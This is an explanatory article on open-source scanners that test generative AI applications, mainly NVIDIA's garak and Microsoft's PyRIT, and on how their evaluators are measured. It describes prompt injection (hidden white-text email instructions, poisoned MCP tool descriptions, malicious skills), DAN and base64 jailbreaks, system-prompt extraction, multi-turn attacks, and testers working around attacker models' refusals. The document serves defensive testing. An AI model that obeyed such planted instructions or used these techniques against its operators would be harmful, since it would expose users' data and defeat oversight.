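# Vendor-released open-source security scanners for generative AI applications

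## What the scanners look for and how they work

A security scanner for generative AI is a program that automatically tests an AI application, or inspects its components, and reports weaknesses an attacker could use. Several large technology vendors, which sell AI models, chips, cloud services or security products, give such programs away with their source code. NVIDIA publishes garak, Microsoft publishes PyRIT, Tencent publishes AI-Infra-Guard, and Cisco has a family of smaller tools for the components of AI agents. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, which began as an independent project.

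The applications are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Developers steer the model largely by writing instructions in ordinary language, and attacks on it take the same form. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their scanner, garak, which sends prompts to a model and analyses the replies, to Nmap, a long-established program that does the same with packets sent to a computer network.

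Some AI security products do neither job. According to *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's Codex Security searches ordinary program code for bugs and suggests fixes. It does not test whether a stranger can talk a chatbot into misbehaving. Guardrails filter a model's inputs and outputs while customers are using it, whereas a scanner runs beforehand or on a schedule and blocks nothing.

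### One application and its weak points

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool and reads the result. The shop's developers have given this one a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers do not see. The agent reads the returns policy and customers' emails, and its tools look up orders, issue refunds and send email. To save time, the developers also downloaded some parts from public sites: an agent skill for handling returns, an MCP server that connects to a courier, and a small extra model that sorts incoming messages.

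The best-known weakness is prompt injection, in which instructions in the model's input make it act against its operator's or user's wishes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the problem to the design of these applications, which send data and instructions to the model through the same channel. A similar design exposed databases to SQL injection decades ago. In the direct form, the attacker is the customer, who types into the chat window that the earlier rules have lapsed and refunds no longer have a limit. In the indirect form, a third party plants the instructions in something the agent will read later, so nothing suspicious appears in the chat window. For example, a fraudster might email the shop a complaint containing a line of white text on a white background that tells the agent to forward the day's other emails to an outside address.

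A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its makers or operator meant it to refuse. In one family of jailbreaks, the user asks the model to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who has no rules. In others, the user encodes the request in base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. NIST explains that the model can still decode the request, but its safety training may not have covered text in that form.

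The agent also holds information that customers should not see, including other people's orders and its own system prompt. NIST cites research in which a handful of fixed queries, including a simple request to repeat the whole conversation, extracted more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* relays advice to assume that outsiders can discover system prompts and to keep passwords out of them.

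A fooled model can do more harm when it has tools, because it can act. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists unsafe chaining among the ways legitimate tools go wrong. For example, a shop's order look-up and email tools are each harmless alone, but a model that uses one after the other can send a customer's home address to a stranger.

The downloaded parts carry risks of their own. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a task. A malicious skill for handling returns could tell the agent to copy order data to an outside server, or include a script that does so. An MCP server offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to these systems,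 explains how attackers write instructions into the descriptions, which the model reads but a person using the interface does not. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found a mild example on the public registry mcp.so, where a description told the model to call a tool named mark_email_as_handled after finishing its current task. Whoever wrote it may have meant no harm, but an attacker could use the same method.

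Loading the extra model is itself a risk. Many model files use pickle, a Python format in which the file contains a small program for rebuilding the saved object. Loading the file runs that program, so a doctored file can execute an attacker's commands on the shop's machine.

Most of these dangers appear on a widely used checklist from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The 2026 edition draws on hundreds of experts and thousands of recorded incidents (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranks first and disclosure of sensitive information second. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, has risen from sixth to third. Supply chain risks, including tampered model files, rank fourth. The order is partly a matter of judgement. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the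 top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the counts would also be low if practitioners were overrating the threat.

### Probing a running target

A probing scanner sends attacks to a running application, the target, and passes each reply to an evaluator, which decides whether the attack succeeded. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found this pairing of attacker and evaluator in all four tools they compared in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*.

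Suppose the shop's engineers scan their agent with garak. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the documentation for the version current in December 2026, lists more than 190 probes, each a set of prompts meant to elicit one kind of failure. The engineers choose a DAN probe.

1. The probe supplies a prompt telling the model to become DAN and answer without restrictions. An optional component can first paraphrase, translate or encode it.
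2. A connector delivers the prompt to the agent and collects the reply. By default garak does this five times for each prompt, which matters because a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next.
3. An evaluator, which garak calls a detector, checks each reply. In the design that Derczynski and colleagues describe, the DAN detector searches for strings such as "DAN", "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken", and a match counts as a successful attack.
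4. garak writes every prompt, reply and verdict to a log, copies the successful attacks to a separate "hit log", and produces a summary that can group the results by OWASP category. If even one attempt succeeded, the summary line reads FAIL and gives the failure rate.

That rate is the attack success rate, or ASR. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it in a form that makes the evaluator's part explicit:

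ASR = (1/N) Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

The sum runs over all N attack attempts, from i = 1 to i = N. In attempt i, xᵢ is the attack prompt and M(xᵢ) is the reply from the target, M. The evaluator, E, takes the prompt and reply together and returns 1 if it classifies the attack as successful and 0 otherwise. If the shop's scan sends 40 prompts five times each, N is 200. If E returns 1 for 30 of those attempts, the ASR is 30/200, or 15%. garak instead prints the count of replies that passed, which here is 170/200.

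The 15% figure is the share of selected attacks that succeeded against one version of the target, as judged by one evaluator. It is not the chance that an attacker gets in, partly because a real attacker who finds a prompt that works can send it again.

The attacks can come from a static list or from a second language model that writes them during the scan. A static list is cheap to run, and engineers can repeat the same attacks after every change to the application. But Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed set of attacks covers only a limited part of what somebody might type. An attacking model can adapt to the target's replies and spread its attempt over several turns, opening with harmless questions. However, it costs more to run, and two scans will rarely be identical.

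### Rules and language models as evaluators

Rule-based evaluators apply fixed tests, such as whether a reply contains a certain phrase. They are fast, take little compute, and always give the same reply the same verdict. They work best when a program can check whether an attack succeeded. For example, one garak probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, whose names an attacker could then register. The detector looks up the package in the public repository to see whether it exists.

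Most failures are harder to detect with keywords. If the shop's agent replies that it cannot take on the role of DAN, the reply contains "DAN", and a keyword rule counts the refusal as a successful attack. Erez and colleagues show the same mistake in a reply that a keyword evaluator marks as a success and a language model correctly classifies as a refusal. Keyword rules can also mistake a successful attack for a refusal. Brokman and colleagues describe a rule in Giskard, a scanner from a company of the same name, that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal when the model had said it was "able and willing to make unethical content".

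The alternative is to have another language model judge the prompt and reply against written criteria. Such a judge can take context into account, but it costs money on every call and makes stranger mistakes. In another example from Brokman and colleagues, the attack asked for two answers, one conventional and one "jailbroken". The target refused in the first and explained in the second how to hide one's digital tracks. The judge's output identified the harmful material but classed the attack as failed because the reply contained a refusal. As a middle option, some tools use small classifiers trained to recognise one type of output, such as toxic language. Erez and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator could change reported scores by up to 33%.

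### Inspecting files

An artefact scanner sends nothing to the running application. It inspects files, ideally before anyone installs them.

According to *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner compares a skill with a library of known malicious patterns, examines its source and compiled code, and analyses what the code would do if it ran. Users can also switch on a stage in which a language model reads the skill for meaning. This stage is useful because, for example, an instruction to save a copy of every order in a shared folder matches no malware pattern, and whether it is theft depends on who owns the folder.

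Scanners for MCP servers work similarly. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes Cisco's MCP Scanner as combining rules and semantic analysis to look for poisoned descriptions and for tools with more privileges than they need. In the mode that *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) tested, the same scanner tracks how data moves through the server's source code and uses a language model to check whether the code's behaviour matches its stated purpose. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard also uses a language model for this kind of analysis.

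Scanners for pickle files use a denylist, an allowlist or a mix of the two. A denylist scanner reports operations known to be dangerous and misses any that are not on its list. An allowlist scanner reports everything outside an approved set, so it catches new tricks but also flags unusual, harmless files. *DITTO* (2026) gives examples of each, along with PickleScan, a hybrid that the model-sharing site Hugging Face uses. False alarms do happen in practice. *DITTO* examined by hand 21 model files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in any of them.

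Unlike probing, inspection can stop a bad file before it does damage. But only a test of the running agent can show how the shop's model will behave when it reads a dubious sentence in a skill.

### Measuring a scanner

Suppose the shop runs an artefact scanner over 1,000 skills from a public marketplace, 20 of which are malicious. These counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
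| Malicious | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real problems that the scanner flags (15 of 20, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems (15 of 64, or about 23%).

The scanner wrongly flags only one in twenty harmless skills, but more than three quarters of its alarms are false because harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones. If 200 of the 1,000 skills were malicious and the scanner's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 79%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the scanned items were malicious.

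A scanner's recall depends on what counts as a problem. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined 67,453 skills from a public registry, 206 of which the registry had labelled malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206, a recall of 6.8%, while the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged 150, or 72.8%. The gap is partly due to SkillSpector looking mainly for risky agent behaviour and VirusTotal for known malware.

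The same measures apply to the evaluator in a probing scanner. Its recall is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes.

Coverage is the share of relevant threats and application parts that a scanner tests at all. The shop faces eight threats: direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, tool misuse, a malicious skill, a malicious MCP server and an unsafe model file. A scan that works only through the chat window can test for direct injection, jailbreaks, data leakage and tool misuse, so its coverage is 50% at best. Its report will contain no findings about the other four, however serious they are. Coverage figures also depend on how finely the list divides threats. A scanner with one prompt-injection probe and a scanner with fifty can both count as covering prompt injection,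 the first category on OWASP's list.

### What the licence permits

An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute a program, including for commercial purposes. garak is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a competitor could build it into a paid product. Anyone who redistributes the code must keep the copyright and licence notices, and the software comes with no warranty.

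In an open-core business model, the basic software is free and open source, and the company sells added features or services. Codex Security, which tests code rather than AI applications, is an extreme case. Constantin reports that OpenAI published the command-line program under an open licence but restricted the scanning engine behind it to approved customers. Even a fully open-source scanner can cost money to use, because using a language model as attacker or evaluator often means paying for every call, sometimes to the vendor that released the scanner.

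## NVIDIA garak: a fixed set of attacks and an error-prone evaluator

Leon Derczynski, a professor of natural language processing at ITU Copenhagen, began garak in spring 2023 during a sabbatical at the University of Washington. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Garak (software)*, the first release came out that June under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. The project later switched to Apache 2.0, which has no such requirement, and NVIDIA has hosted the code since November 2024. Derczynski is now also a principal research scientist at NVIDIA. He leads garak with the team behind NeMo Guardrails, the company's guardrail software, according to NVIDIA's staff profile *Leon Derczynski*.

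Garak changes quickly. Version 0.14.0 came out in February 2026, according to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, and NVIDIA has since released version 0.18.0. The current version can test complete agents as well as bare models and includes Agent Breaker, a probe that attacks an agent through its tools.

### How the parts fit together

garak divides a scan among plug-ins, and users can replace any of them without touching the rest.

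The generator connects garak to the target. Derczynski and colleagues define it as anything that returns text when given text, so it can be a commercial model, a model file on a laptop or a web address. The engineers at the online shop would put their chat service's address in a short configuration file. garak would then test the whole application, with its system prompt and guardrails in place.

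The probe supplies the attack prompts and lists the evaluators that should judge the replies. A component called the harness runs those evaluators. Under the default settings, whoever wrote the probe therefore decides which evaluators are used.

Buffs are optional components that reword or encode prompts before they reach the target. The idea comes from fuzzing, where testers feed a program many slightly altered inputs to see which one breaks it. A buff can turn one prompt into several, but they all use the same attack.

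Most of garak's evaluators are simple. Erez and colleagues found that 82% of the evaluators in version 0.13.2 applied fixed rules and 18% used a trained model. One common rule looks for refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. The list of phrases comes from old ChatGPT conversations, according to garak's documentation, so a model that refuses with different wording can fail the test.

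The report stage turns the verdicts into scores. Besides the attack success rate, garak's *Reporting* describes a measure of the danger from a patient attacker, hit@k, which estimates how often at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds. For a prompt that garak sent n times, with c successes, the standard formula is

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all failed. With five attempts and one success, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 40%, and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages these values over all the prompts.

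### Where the Nmap comparison holds

Garak uses a target's replies to work out which attacks succeed, much as Nmap uses a computer's replies to work out which services are running on it. Both let people without special expertise run a large collection of checks written by experts. Derczynski and colleagues also compare garak to Metasploit, a library of ready-made attacks on ordinary software, because contributors can add a new attack as a small piece of code.

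The comparison with Nmap is weaker for interpreting replies. Published standards define what a network reply means, so Nmap can interpret most replies by fixed rules, but no similar standard defines when an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. Garak's user guide *Understanding detectors* says this is "not easy to determine", and a person cannot check the tens of thousands of replies that a probe may produce.

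A pass can also be misleading. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, ChatGPT did much worse on the encoding probes than text-babbage-001, an older and weaker OpenAI model. The older model probably did better because it could not decode most of the messages and so could not follow them.

In their 2024 paper, Derczynski and colleagues argue that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because each user configures the tool differently and a failure that matters in one application may be harmless in another. Garak's current reports nevertheless compare each result with those of other recently tested systems. They give a Z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations, and convert it into a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The comparison gives useful context for a raw percentage, but it also encourages users to rank models, which Derczynski and colleagues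 warned against.

### The limits stated in 2024

As Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged, a garak scan cannot give a comprehensive answer about security, because the vulnerabilities of language models form an open class and nobody can list them all, even for a single model.

Fixed prompts also become less useful over time. Once they are public, developers can train models to resist them, and the prompts may enter the training data by accident. Scores then rise while the list becomes less representative of current attacks. garak's early remedy was an attacking model, a version of the small language model GPT-2 that the team trained on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot into bad behaviour. It drew toxic replies from all seven models they tested, at rates from 26.7% for OPT 6.7B down to 1.0% for GPT-3.5. But the team acknowledged that these conversations were also stale,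 since other developers had used them to teach models what to avoid. garak can retrain the attacker on attacks that succeeded in a user's own scans.

In 2024 the probes were only in English. Buffs can now translate prompts, although the documentation still lists English as the language of several probes, including Agent Breaker.

The 2024 version also ignored the wider system, including code execution and weak access controls. Agent Breaker partly fills this gap. garak's documentation describes the procedure, which would run as follows at the shop:

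1. The engineers list the agent's purpose and its tools. If they leave the tools out, the probe asks the agent what it has.
2. An attacking model studies each tool, such as the one that issues refunds, and looks for ways to misuse it.
3. It writes an attack and sends it to the agent in a new conversation.
4. A language model reads the agent's reply and decides whether the attack worked. If it did not, the attacker studies the failure and tries again, by default up to five times per tool.

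The last step is the weak point. According to garak's documentation, the evaluator receives the attack, a description of the suspected weakness and the agent's reply, but no record of what the tools did. If the agent announces a refund that the payment system then rejects, the evaluator could record a successful attack. It could also miss a real one if the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger and then replies with a bland apology. By default, OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b acts as both attacker and evaluator. Agent Breaker is also off by default, so the shop's engineers could run every active probe without using it.

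Whether a reply counts as a failure depends on the application. Derczynski and colleagues argue that without a policy for the model, "there is no failure mode". Writing code might be off limits for the shop's agent, but it is what a programming assistant is for. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer feature that separates the behaviour an attack seeks from the technique used to obtain it. The feature is meant to check first whether the target does the thing when simply asked, because if it does, a later "successful" jailbreak proves little. As of July 2026, the developers called the feature "experimental and incomplete".

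The 2024 paper described measurements of the evaluators' performance as fragile and said that a precise evaluation might need newly labelled replies for each model. It did not report how often the evaluators were wrong.

### Swapping the evaluator

Erez and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu's European research arm, set out to measure this in March 2026. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, and set the models to give nearly the same reply every time. The paper reports about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. (Its appendix gives a maximum of 1,800 per scan, which would allow only 16,200 over nine scans, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.)

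They then kept every reply and changed only the evaluator. garak's default evaluators judged the replies, and so did xAI's Grok 4.1, following one general set of instructions for recognising a successful attack. For each category, the researchers calculated how often the two verdicts differed:

D = (1/N) Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

E₁ and E₂ are the two evaluators, xᵢ is an attack prompt, and yᵢ is the target's reply. The term in braces counts as 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match, so D is the share of the N replies on which the evaluators disagreed.

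D exceeded 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% for Continuation, which tests whether a model will complete a slur, to 97% for Misleading, which tests whether it will go along with a false claim.

To determine which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a referee. They gave it the probe's goal, the prompt and the reply, but neither of the earlier verdicts. "Accuracy" in the study therefore means agreement with GPT-5.2. Across the 22 disputed categories, the default evaluators averaged 72% and Grok 89%. The 72% applies only to the disputed part of garak, because the average excludes the three categories where the evaluators nearly always agreed.

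| Category | What the probe tests | Default evaluators | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Going along with a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Writing malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | Producing unintended text after repeating a word many times | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| DAN | Adopting a persona without rules | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Latent Injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document | 89.3% | 91.3% |
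| Package Hallucination | Recommending software packages that do not exist | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| TAP | Yielding to jailbreaks that another model refined | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | Reproducing text from the training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Most of garak's default evaluators were mediocre or good, but a few were very poor. The results for Misleading, MalwareGen and Divergence account for about 60% of the total gap between the default evaluators and Grok. Without these three, the default average rises to 81% and Grok's falls to 88%.

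### Why the results differ by category

The evaluator's errors are easiest to explain for MalwareGen, whose prompts ask for things like a keylogger or code to disable antivirus software. The evaluator searches the reply for patterns typical of programming languages and counts any code as a successful attack. A model would therefore fail if it refused to write a keylogger but offered a harmless script for checking which programs are running. According to garak's documentation, its developers tuned the evaluator "for recall rather than precision". The evaluator could be a sensible first filter if a person then read the flagged replies, but it is a poor way to score a model.

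The result for the Misleading probe is stranger. The evaluator was right only 2.0% of the time, while random guessing would be right about half the time. It must be detecting a real difference between replies but labeling them backwards, since reversing every verdict would make it 98% accurate. The cause could be a swapped label in garak or in the study's own code, or opposite definitions of success. Erez and colleagues report the figure without tracing the cause. garak's documentation gives an accuracy of 95% for the trained model that judges this probe by default. The two figures come from different data, but hard replies alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 2.0% is probably a sign that something was broken rather than a measure of how well small classifiers do this job.

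A simple rule worked better than a language model for Leak Replay. Its probes ask the target to complete a known text, such as a passage from a Guardian article, and the evaluator checks whether the reply starts with the missing words, which garak has stored. Grok did not have those words and had to judge whether the continuation looked like the real text. The two other language models that Erez and colleagues tried did even worse than Grok. GPT-4o scored 60.7% and Microsoft's small Phi-4 scored 57.0%.

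GPT-5.2 did not have the answer either, since its instructions list only the probe's goal, the prompt and the reply. When the string match and the referee disagreed over a leaked passage, the string match may well have been right, yet the study counts each such case as a string-match error. The same doubt applies to Package Hallucination, because garak's rule can look up each package, while both language models had to rely on memory. Grok's 96.3% there may partly reflect the two models making the same mistakes. Burton, Shala and Das of the security company Trend Micro found in *LLM as a Judge* that language-model evaluators can miss hallucinated packages and that adversarial prompts can trick them.

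### How far a score can move

Erez and colleagues report a maximum shift of 33%, meaning 33 percentage points in either direction. For each category, they calculate a range of ASR ± r, where r is the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. If the models disagreed on 20 of 100 replies, the range extends 20 points above and below the ASR.

The 20-point change in ASR is a worst case, because it would occur only if every disagreement ran the same way. If Grok counted ten successes that GPT-5.2 rejected and rejected ten that GPT-5.2 counted, their scores would be identical. The range also compares only two language models and leaves out garak's default evaluators, which did worse on average. The 33-point maximum doesn't fit the paper's own accuracy figures. Grok matched the referee on only 59.5% of replies in the Topic category, which tests whether a model will discuss controversial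 subjects, so the same formula would give a range of about 40 points there.

In published garak results, scores vary widely with the evaluator. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open archive that accepts garak results, lists the verdicts of several evaluators on the same replies. One record covers 150 replies from Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B to the Misleading probe (AVID, 2026). The default evaluator put the ASR at 35%, a keyword rule at 49%, and a classifier that looks for contradictions at 78%. For a Mistral Small model, AVID reports 18% from the default evaluator and 63% from the contradiction classifier.

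Part of this spread arises because the evaluators check for different things. For example, a reply can decline to endorse a claim without contradicting it. The difference is extreme in a test that asked Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it to repeat a string many times. AVID reports that 35 of 36 replies passed the evaluator that looks for unintended text and none passed the one that looks for a refusal. A model that repeats a string as asked has not refused anything, so the refusal check was not useful here. But a reader who saw only that check's score would conclude that every attack had worked.

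### Which evaluators to replace

Replacing every default evaluator with Grok, which had the higher average, would be a large improvement, but it was not the best option in the study. The default evaluators did better in four of the 22 categories: Leak Replay, TAP, ANSI Escape and AV Spam Scanning. The last two check whether the target will output terminal control codes or known test strings for malware and spam filters, which a program can recognise exactly.

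Erez and colleagues replaced the evaluators with Grok one at a time, starting with those where the gain was largest. The first few replacements raised average accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. The next group raised it to 88.6%, at an added cost of $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell to 89.3% when Grok judged everything, which added $5.25. The scan cost about $15 before these additions.

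The peak is only 0.6 points above full replacement, which is too little to base a policy on, especially since the researchers chose the order of replacement and measured the result on the same replies. Cost is a better reason to be selective. The $1.66 version gets within a point of full replacement for less than a third of the extra money. Latent Injection uses long documents as prompts and accounted for 47% of the text Grok read, or roughly $2.50 per scan, while Grok's advantage there was two points. Even $5.25 is little for a company that scans once before a launch, but it adds up for a team that scans after every software change.

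A majority vote among Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4 reached 88.1%, slightly below Grok alone, because the two weaker models sometimes outvoted Grok.

These results support using a rule to evaluate attacks whose success a program can check, such as attempts to make a model leak a passage, and usually a language model for attacks whose success depends on what the reply means, such as requests for malware.

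### How reliable the reference labels are

All the accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's verdicts. To check those verdicts, the paper's first author labelled 200 randomly chosen replies by hand. The author's labels matched GPT-5.2's on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled the attack a success and the author labelled it a failure. The other four were the reverse.

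That is good agreement for a task like this, and enough to make the general finding credible. If the author was always right and GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of all replies, the worst case is that every error counted against the default evaluators and in favour of Grok. The true averages would then be about 79% and 82%, with Grok still slightly ahead. Some errors probably had this effect, because two language models with similar instructions are likely to make similar mistakes, but it is much less likely that all of them did.

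The check is less informative about individual categories, because 200 replies across 25 categories average only eight each. Four of the disagreements were in Encoding, three in ANSI Escape and three in Topic, so the referee may have been wrong on a large share of the replies in those categories. Grok's 73.7% on Encoding and 59.5% on Topic could therefore be much too high or too low. Only one person labelled the replies, so we also can't tell whether other people would agree with the labels, especially in ambiguous cases such as a model that decodes half of a forbidden message. The paper compares only GPT-5.2 with human labels, and nobody has checked the 72% for garak's own evaluators directly against human judgement.

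These doubts don't affect the disagreement rates, which can be measured without deciding which evaluator is right. The rates show that a user who swapped evaluators would get different verdicts on the same replies.

### What garak has changed since

The garak team does not appear to have published a reply to the study, but it had already begun to measure its own evaluators. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the developers test them on labelled replies and rank them by F1, which combines precision and recall:

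F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

An evaluator with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.90 scores about 0.85. The developers call anything above 0.8 excellent and anything at or below 0.2 critical. The page's sample results file, dated January 2026, two months before the study, puts the number of evaluators tested at 38. Some evaluators still have no score. The labels come partly from people and partly from a group of language models, so garak's measurements partly depend on machine judgement, which the study also relies on.

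Garak's reports now use these measurements. By default, garak prints a confidence interval beside any attack success rate based on at least 30 results. If the developers have measured the evaluator's error rates, the interval accounts for them. Otherwise, the calculation assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes, so the interval covers only the random variation from sampling replies. It can then be narrow even when the reported rate is badly wrong.

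Users can also choose better evaluators. garak offers a refusal classifier trained on about 19,900 artificial examples, which does not depend on a list of old ChatGPT phrases, and a general evaluator that uses a language model of their choice. The defaults have changed less. According to garak's latest documentation, the malware probes still use the evaluator that flags any code, and its developers say that more advanced approaches "would be a welcome contribution".

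## Microsoft PyRIT and the 2024 comparison of four free tools

garak comes with most of its attacks already written. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, began as a workbench for people who devise their own. Its first users were Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's AI products before release so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds. In 2021 Microsoft had released Counterfit, a tool for attacking older kinds of machine learning, but it did not suit generative AI. The red team therefore started writing one-off scripts in 2022 and added features as it needed them. Microsoft (2024) published the result that February.

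The team wanted automation because manual testing was repetitive. A model's answers vary, so testers had to try several strategies, several times each, for every type of harm and kind of input. In one exercise on a Copilot product, the team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and had PyRIT score the replies, all in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft does not report how many of those scores were correct, so the exercise shows PyRIT's speed but not its accuracy. Microsoft also warns that PyRIT does not replace manual testing, which the company still uses to find blind spots. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by the same team, describes a shift from "fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation".

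According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the current release, version 1.2.1, has three parts: a command-line scanner, a browser interface called CoPyRIT for people who want to hold the conversation themselves, and a Python framework for building new tests. PyRIT can connect to models from most large providers. It can also operate a web page, so the online shop's engineers could test the same chat window that customers use.

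Microsoft's *Scenarios* lists ten ready-made tests, each of which combines attack techniques, a set of harmful requests and a scorer (PyRIT's word for an evaluator). They cover areas such as jailbreaks, malware, scams, data leaks and harm to users in a mental health crisis. One imitates garak's encoding probe and uses the same data. Most scenarios first send each request undisguised, so the user can see whether the attack technique made a difference. The default runs are small. For example, the general test for harmful content takes at most four requests from each of seven datasets, so it is only a quick check.

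### How a multi-turn attack runs

Suppose the shop's engineers want to know whether a customer could talk the agent into revealing somebody else's address. A multi-turn attack in PyRIT would go roughly like this:

1. The engineers write down the goal, a test for success and a maximum number of turns. They also choose one language model to attack and another to score.
2. The attacking model writes an opening message, and the shop's agent replies.
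3. The scorer reads the reply and decides whether the attack has reached its goal.
4. If it has not, PyRIT passes the score back to the attacking model, which writes its next message in response. The loop ends when the scorer reports success or the turns run out.

Strategies differ mainly in how the attacker chooses its next message. Crescendo starts with something innocuous and escalates a little with each message. TAP ("tree of attacks with pruning") explores several continuations and drops the unpromising ones.

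A fixed list of attacks can include a second message, but that message cannot depend on the reply to the first. This matters when a reply reveals something an attacker can use. The shop's agent might refuse a direct request for an address but explain, when asked about lost parcels, that it confirms addresses for couriers. An attacking model could then pose as a courier. Someone writing a general list of attacks would not know about that rule. A multi-turn test can also show whether the agent keeps refusing as a conversation goes on, even if each message looks harmless by itself.

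In the comparison by Brokman and colleagues, PyRIT's single-turn jailbreaks succeeded 9% of the time against GPT-4o, and its multi-turn attacks 45%. The gap was also large for Cohere's Command-R (8% and 31%), but negligible for Meta's Llama 3 8B (7% and 9%) and reversed for Mistral Small (30% and 19%). These figures are rough because the paper lists only 20 multi-turn attacks, and nine successes in 20 (45%) would fit a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts also cannot produce rates of 31%, 19% or 9%, so the researchers may have run each attack several times. The multi-turn attacks may also have had different goals from the single-turn ones.

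Each turn needs three calls, one each to the attacker, the target and the scorer, so a test of 100 goals with a limit of five turns could take 1,500 calls.

A scoring mistake also does more damage than it would in a scan with fixed prompts. If the scorer wrongly reports success on the second turn, the conversation stops, and the engineers never see an attack that would have worked on the fourth. If it misses a real success, the attacker changes its approach even though the attack has already worked. Erez and colleagues could replace garak's evaluators and rescore the same stored replies. Rescoring a PyRIT conversation can correct the verdict, but it cannot supply the missing turns.

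### What the user has to supply

PyRIT users must choose the attacker and scorer themselves, which is not easy. Many established models refuse to write attacks, according to *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, so testers must keep finding ways around the refusals. The quality of attacks and scores also varies between models. Testers must also choose worthwhile goals, keep the attacks up to date and investigate the results. The Alliance warns that beginners may find the options daunting.

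Brokman and colleagues reached a similar view. They found PyRIT the most customisable of the four tools they tried, but said it needed "significant prompt engineering" and best suited red teams that write their own tests. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) criticises PyRIT and garak because the operator has to configure and run them, and cannot simply describe an objective in ordinary language. The paper promotes an agent from the company Dreadnode that accepts such descriptions, so the criticism is partly a sales pitch. It is fair for custom tests, though, since a new PyRIT scenario is still Python code with its own list of techniques, dataset and scorer.

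Some of the Alliance's criticisms look dated. It found few ready-made scenarios and no official library of attacks, but it used components from older releases, including a DuckDB database for storing conversations. Microsoft's *PyRIT* home page now lists SQLite and Azure SQL for storage, and the ready-made scenarios come with default datasets.

The Alliance's objection about agents is more serious. The version of PyRIT it examined could evaluate an agent's text but could not detect which tools the agent called. Like garak's Agent Breaker, it could therefore miss a harmful action that came with a harmless reply. Users can connect PyRIT to an agent's logs, but they have to build the connection themselves.

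### PyRIT inside Azure

Microsoft also uses PyRIT in a commercial service that supplies several of these missing parts. *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a preview that added PyRIT to Azure AI Foundry (now Microsoft Foundry), Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Customers pay for the safety evaluations each run uses.

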